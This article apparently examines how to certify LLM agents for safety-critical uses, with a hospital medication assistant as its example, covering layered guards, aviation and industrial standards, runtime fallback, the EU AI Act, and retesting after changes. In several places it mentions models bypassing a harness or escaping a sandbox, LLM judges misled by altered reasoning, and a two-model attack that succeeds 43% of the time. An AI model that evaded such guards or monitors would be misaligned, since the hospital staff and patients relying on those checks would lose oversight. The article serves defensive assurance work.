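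A weak layer limits the guarantee for the whole system. In Bensalem and colleagues' illustration, guarantees of 95%, 90% and 92% for three layers give the system a lower bound of 77%. If the check on the state of the world drops from 90% to 75%, the bound falls to 62%, and raising the other two layers to 99% brings it only to 73%.

The paper also gives a bound that adds the chances that each pair of layers fails together. It is an upper bound, not the tighter lower bound the paper claims, because the formula counts as safe any run in which all three layers fail. In the paper's example, it gives 83.0%, while the exact figure is 82.6%. A hospital that used it as a minimum would overstate the system's safety.

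### Are three layers necessary?

The argument about timing is sound. The potassium infusion needs a check just before its release because the latest test result isn't available to any earlier check. The claim that exactly three layers are necessary is weaker.

Bensalem and colleagues prove that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages either breaks one of their requirements or recreates the three stages inside one component. Under their definition, a single program that checks the request, then the test results and then the pump's flow counts as three stages. The proof therefore concerns when checks happen and doesn't require three separate programs. They reply that hidden stages are harder to audit and that nobody can estimate each one's reliability separately, which is a good practical reason to keep the stages visible.

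The proof also assumes that the system has a complete plan before it observes anything. An orchestrator that chooses each call after reading the last result has no such plan. The medication assistant has to read the patient's record before it can decide what to order, so the harness must check intent again at every call. The last layer controls physical movement, so it doesn't apply if the assistant only enters orders in a database.

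Three problems remain open. First, nobody has a good method for estimating the probabilities from LLM traces, because each step depends on earlier ones and one model may cause failures in several layers. Second, contracts need to weaken gradually when an assumption is slightly wrong, which requires a way to measure how far one behaviour is from another. Third, the design covers only a single agent, and several agents would need a further layer to trace each instruction back to a human with the authority to give it.

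Bensalem and colleagues also answer four objections:

- **A model could learn to be safe.** They see training as a complement, because contracts allow people to certify each part.
- **Yes-or-no guarantees would be better.** They agree where such guarantees are possible, but argue that an LLM's randomness rules them out for a whole system.
- **Three checks take time.** They limit the design to agents that plan more slowly than the checks run.
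- **A safe system could block everything.** They concede that the bounds do not cover usefulness.

For rules about the order of calls, Gu and Zhu's proof holds whatever the LLM proposes, so the second answer is too strong. Only the proof's assumptions, such as that every test result is reported, are a matter of probability.

### What safety engineers already require

The aviation software standard DO-178C sets requirements according to how bad a failure would be. If a failure could cause a crash, tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

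The hospital's guard allows an order if the pharmacist accepted the dose, the dose has not changed since, and the approval has not been used for another order. Four tests cover this check fully: one in which all three conditions hold, and one for each condition failing alone. If the programmer forgot the last condition, three tests would fully cover the remaining two, and the fault would remain. DO-178C reduces this risk by requiring testers to derive tests from the written requirements before they measure coverage, so the requirement that each approval be used for only one order would get its own test.

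This works for the guard but not for the LLM. The program that runs an LLM mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, so a single reply can exercise almost all of its code. Richard and colleagues note that structural coverage does not correspond neatly to learned behaviour and that the proposed replacements are hard to interpret. DO-178C also expects tests of control coupling, the ways one component can affect whether another runs. In the medication assistant, any component's result may lead the model to call any component next, which gives 36 ordered pairs, not counting longer sequences.

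IEC 61508, a functional safety standard used for industrial control systems, assigns safety functions one of four integrity levels. For a function in frequent use, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The hospital's top claim allows about one harmful event in 22 million hours, which corresponds to level 3. The standard's 2010 edition advises against dynamic reconfiguration and AI-based fault correction from level 2 upwards, so an orchestrator would be poorly suited to a role inside a safety function. But the level applies only to the safety function, so the hospital could assign level 3 to the guard and treat the LLM as an untrusted source of proposals, if it can show that the LLM cannot interfere with the guard.

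### Switching to a simple controller

Runtime assurance goes further than a guard because it takes over when the complex, untrusted controller fails. A monitor switches control to a simple, verified controller, and it has to do so while that controller can still keep the system safe.

Suppose an LLM directs a drone that must not cross a boundary. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 4 metres per second every second, the drone needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. If switching takes half a second, the drone covers another 10 metres, so the monitor must start switching at least 60 metres from the boundary. If the LLM took five seconds to reply, the drone would travel 100 metres before receiving the order to brake.

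*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) recommends a similar division of labour. The LLM adjusts goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a fast certified controller keeps the machine stable. If a call to the LLM fails, the last settings stay in force. A wrong setting counts as a disturbance, and the machine stays close to its target as long as disturbances stay within a limit the fast controller can tolerate. The paper calls this a design template, not a theorem, and identifies the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's main open problem. An LLM can be wrong by any amount, such as writing 50 mg for 5 mg, so ordinary code has to enforce the limit.

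The medication assistant's fallback is to hand the case to a doctor. The pump needs its own fallback. Stopping the infusion is not always safe, because a patient may depend on a continuous supply of the drug to maintain their blood pressure. For such a drug, it may be safer to continue at the last approved rate and call a nurse. The hospital would have to choose and test a fallback for each type of drug.

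### The law and runtime choices

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components in critical infrastructure and in products, such as robot-assisted surgery, among the high-risk uses. An orchestrator and a fixed workflow with the same use would therefore fall into the same class, even though the workflow is much easier to verify.

The EU AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

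The later date would probably apply to a medication assistant that is part of a medical device. The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that features that only assist users are no longer automatically high-risk if their failure does not endanger health or safety. The medication assistant would be unlikely to qualify for this exception.

Much of the detail may come from rules for particular industries. Machinery with AI components now has to meet only the machinery rules, which must provide equivalent protection. For medical devices, Loyens & Loeff's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) describes a mechanism in the provisional agreement of May 2026 that can limit the AI Act's requirements where equivalent product rules already apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also amends the EU's aviation regulation.

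Ferrando points out that the AI Act, DO-178C and the car safety standard ISO 26262 all demand structured evidence and traceability. An engineer can trace the rule "no order without approval" to a few lines in the guard, but not to anything specific inside an LLM. Ferrando argues that certification has to start accepting evidence that monitors collect during operation, alongside evidence gathered in advance.

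### Lessons from military command

The armed forces face the same problem with higher stakes. In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems. Richard and colleagues report that the agents present commanders with options and that the department has promised rigorous testing and oversight.

An agent that only presents options still has influence, because it chooses which sources to consult and therefore what the commander sees. The medication assistant has similar influence when it summarizes a patient's record for the pharmacist.

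Richard and colleagues examined how much confidence current tests can justify. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind the practices. They concluded that agents weaken all eight assumptions.

| Group | What testers assume | Invented military example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | They can sort behaviour into classes and know the inputs and tools in advance | Two troop reassignments look alike, but one leaves the main force unprotected |
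| Stability | Repeated runs are comparable, old evidence stays valid and the goal stays fixed | A system passes its own guesses to the next shift as if they were observations |
| Composition | Tests of components predict how the whole system behaves | Three agents produce valid plans that assume different timetables |
| Supervision | A human understands the system and has time to intervene | Officers approve proposals faster than they can review them |

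The researchers propose ten narrower claims that tests could support instead of a general claim that a system is safe. For example, testers could show that an agent is reliable in one defined role, that code checks its high-consequence actions before they happen (as the hospital's guard does), or that its behaviour varies only within a stated range between runs. Most of the proposed methods are new and nobody has validated them in military command, though classified programmes may have better ones. The researchers inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and tests, and did not measure how often the assumptions fail in practice.

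Some of the evidence they collected affects how the hospital should interpret its tests. In one experiment, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the false-positive rate of LLM judges by up to 90%. The property automaton avoids this weakness because it checks only calls and their outcomes. In another study, the reported effects of seven of ten designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs. A hospital needs to measure that variation before comparing two versions of its assistant.

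The study leaves human supervision for later research, but the hospital's whole case for using the system depends on supervision by the pharmacist. Richard and colleagues observe that approval rates rise both when a system improves and when approval becomes routine, so a high rate could mean either. They recommend recording when people reject a proposal and why. The hospital could also plant wrong doses in a simulation to test whether pharmacists catch them. But even if pharmacists caught 300 out of 300 planted errors, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate would still be 1%, and people who expect a test may be more careful than usual.

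### What to recheck after a change

An assurance case applies only to the versions it names, so every change requires checking which evidence still holds. Changing the model invalidates evidence about its behaviour but often leaves evidence about the guard valid.

| Change | Still valid | Needs rechecking |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Product search and proof of the guard | Completion rate, handovers, retries, quality of summaries, attempts to bypass the harness |
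| New instructions | The same | The same behaviour, starting with the cases the instructions were meant to change |
| New tool | Proof of the unchanged guard code | Product search with the tool included, its permissions, the model's choice of tools |
| Updated tool | Proof of the unchanged guard code | Whether the tool's effects still match the formal model |
| New safety rule | Recorded traces that contain the necessary events | Product search, guard code, replay of old traces |
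| New ward | Proof of the guard | Mix of patients, reporting of results, staff response times |

The sandbox needs new tests after a model change even if the sandbox itself is unchanged, because a more capable model may find a route that the old one missed. Bensalem and colleagues note that their contracts carry over to a new model but that testers must estimate all the probabilities again. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) transfers no evidence from one deployment to another. This rule is sensible for completion rates but too strict for a proof about identical code, where the hospital only has to show that the proof's assumptions also hold on the new ward.

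RobotCorp's top claim also covers future updates. The hospital could extend its claim about the guard to future models that can't bypass the harness, but it can't promise that those models will finish as many cases or write equally accurate summaries.

When the agents in a team change, the whole team needs to be tested. Richard and colleagues report that the attack combining two safe models worked 43% of the time, while each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. Testing a replacement agent separately would miss this.

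Software can enforce part of the process. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao attaches machine-readable safety claims to each model, dataset or tool. Each claim contains a measured value, the conditions under which it holds, and a digital fingerprint of the exact version tested. If a required claim is missing or its value is too low, an automatic gate blocks the deployment. A changed tool would have a different fingerprint, so its old test result would no longer count.

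The gate also needs correct rules for combining claims. In one of Zhao's examples, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, and the combined system receives the lower score. That rule would be wrong for three layers that must all work. If each layer has a 99% chance of working, the rule would give 99% for the whole system, but the chance that all three work could be as low as 97%.

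A system's behavior can change without a new version number. An assistant that remembers earlier patients may behave differently after a month even though its software is the same, and a model provider may update a model without changing its name. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the certified system and replaying a sample of live requests through it. If the live assistant hands 6% of these cases to a doctor and the copy hands over 2%, somebody needs to find out why. Starting each run with an empty memory would remove one source of drift.

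The hospital doesn't have to repeat the full approval process for every small change. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which Richard and colleagues cite, describes plans that authorize a limited range of changes to a medical device in advance. The hospital's plan could allow corrections to the wording of ward messages after a short test, but require a full review before anyone adds a tool that can change a dose. The plan would also need to set an expiry date and name a person with the authority to switch the assistant off.
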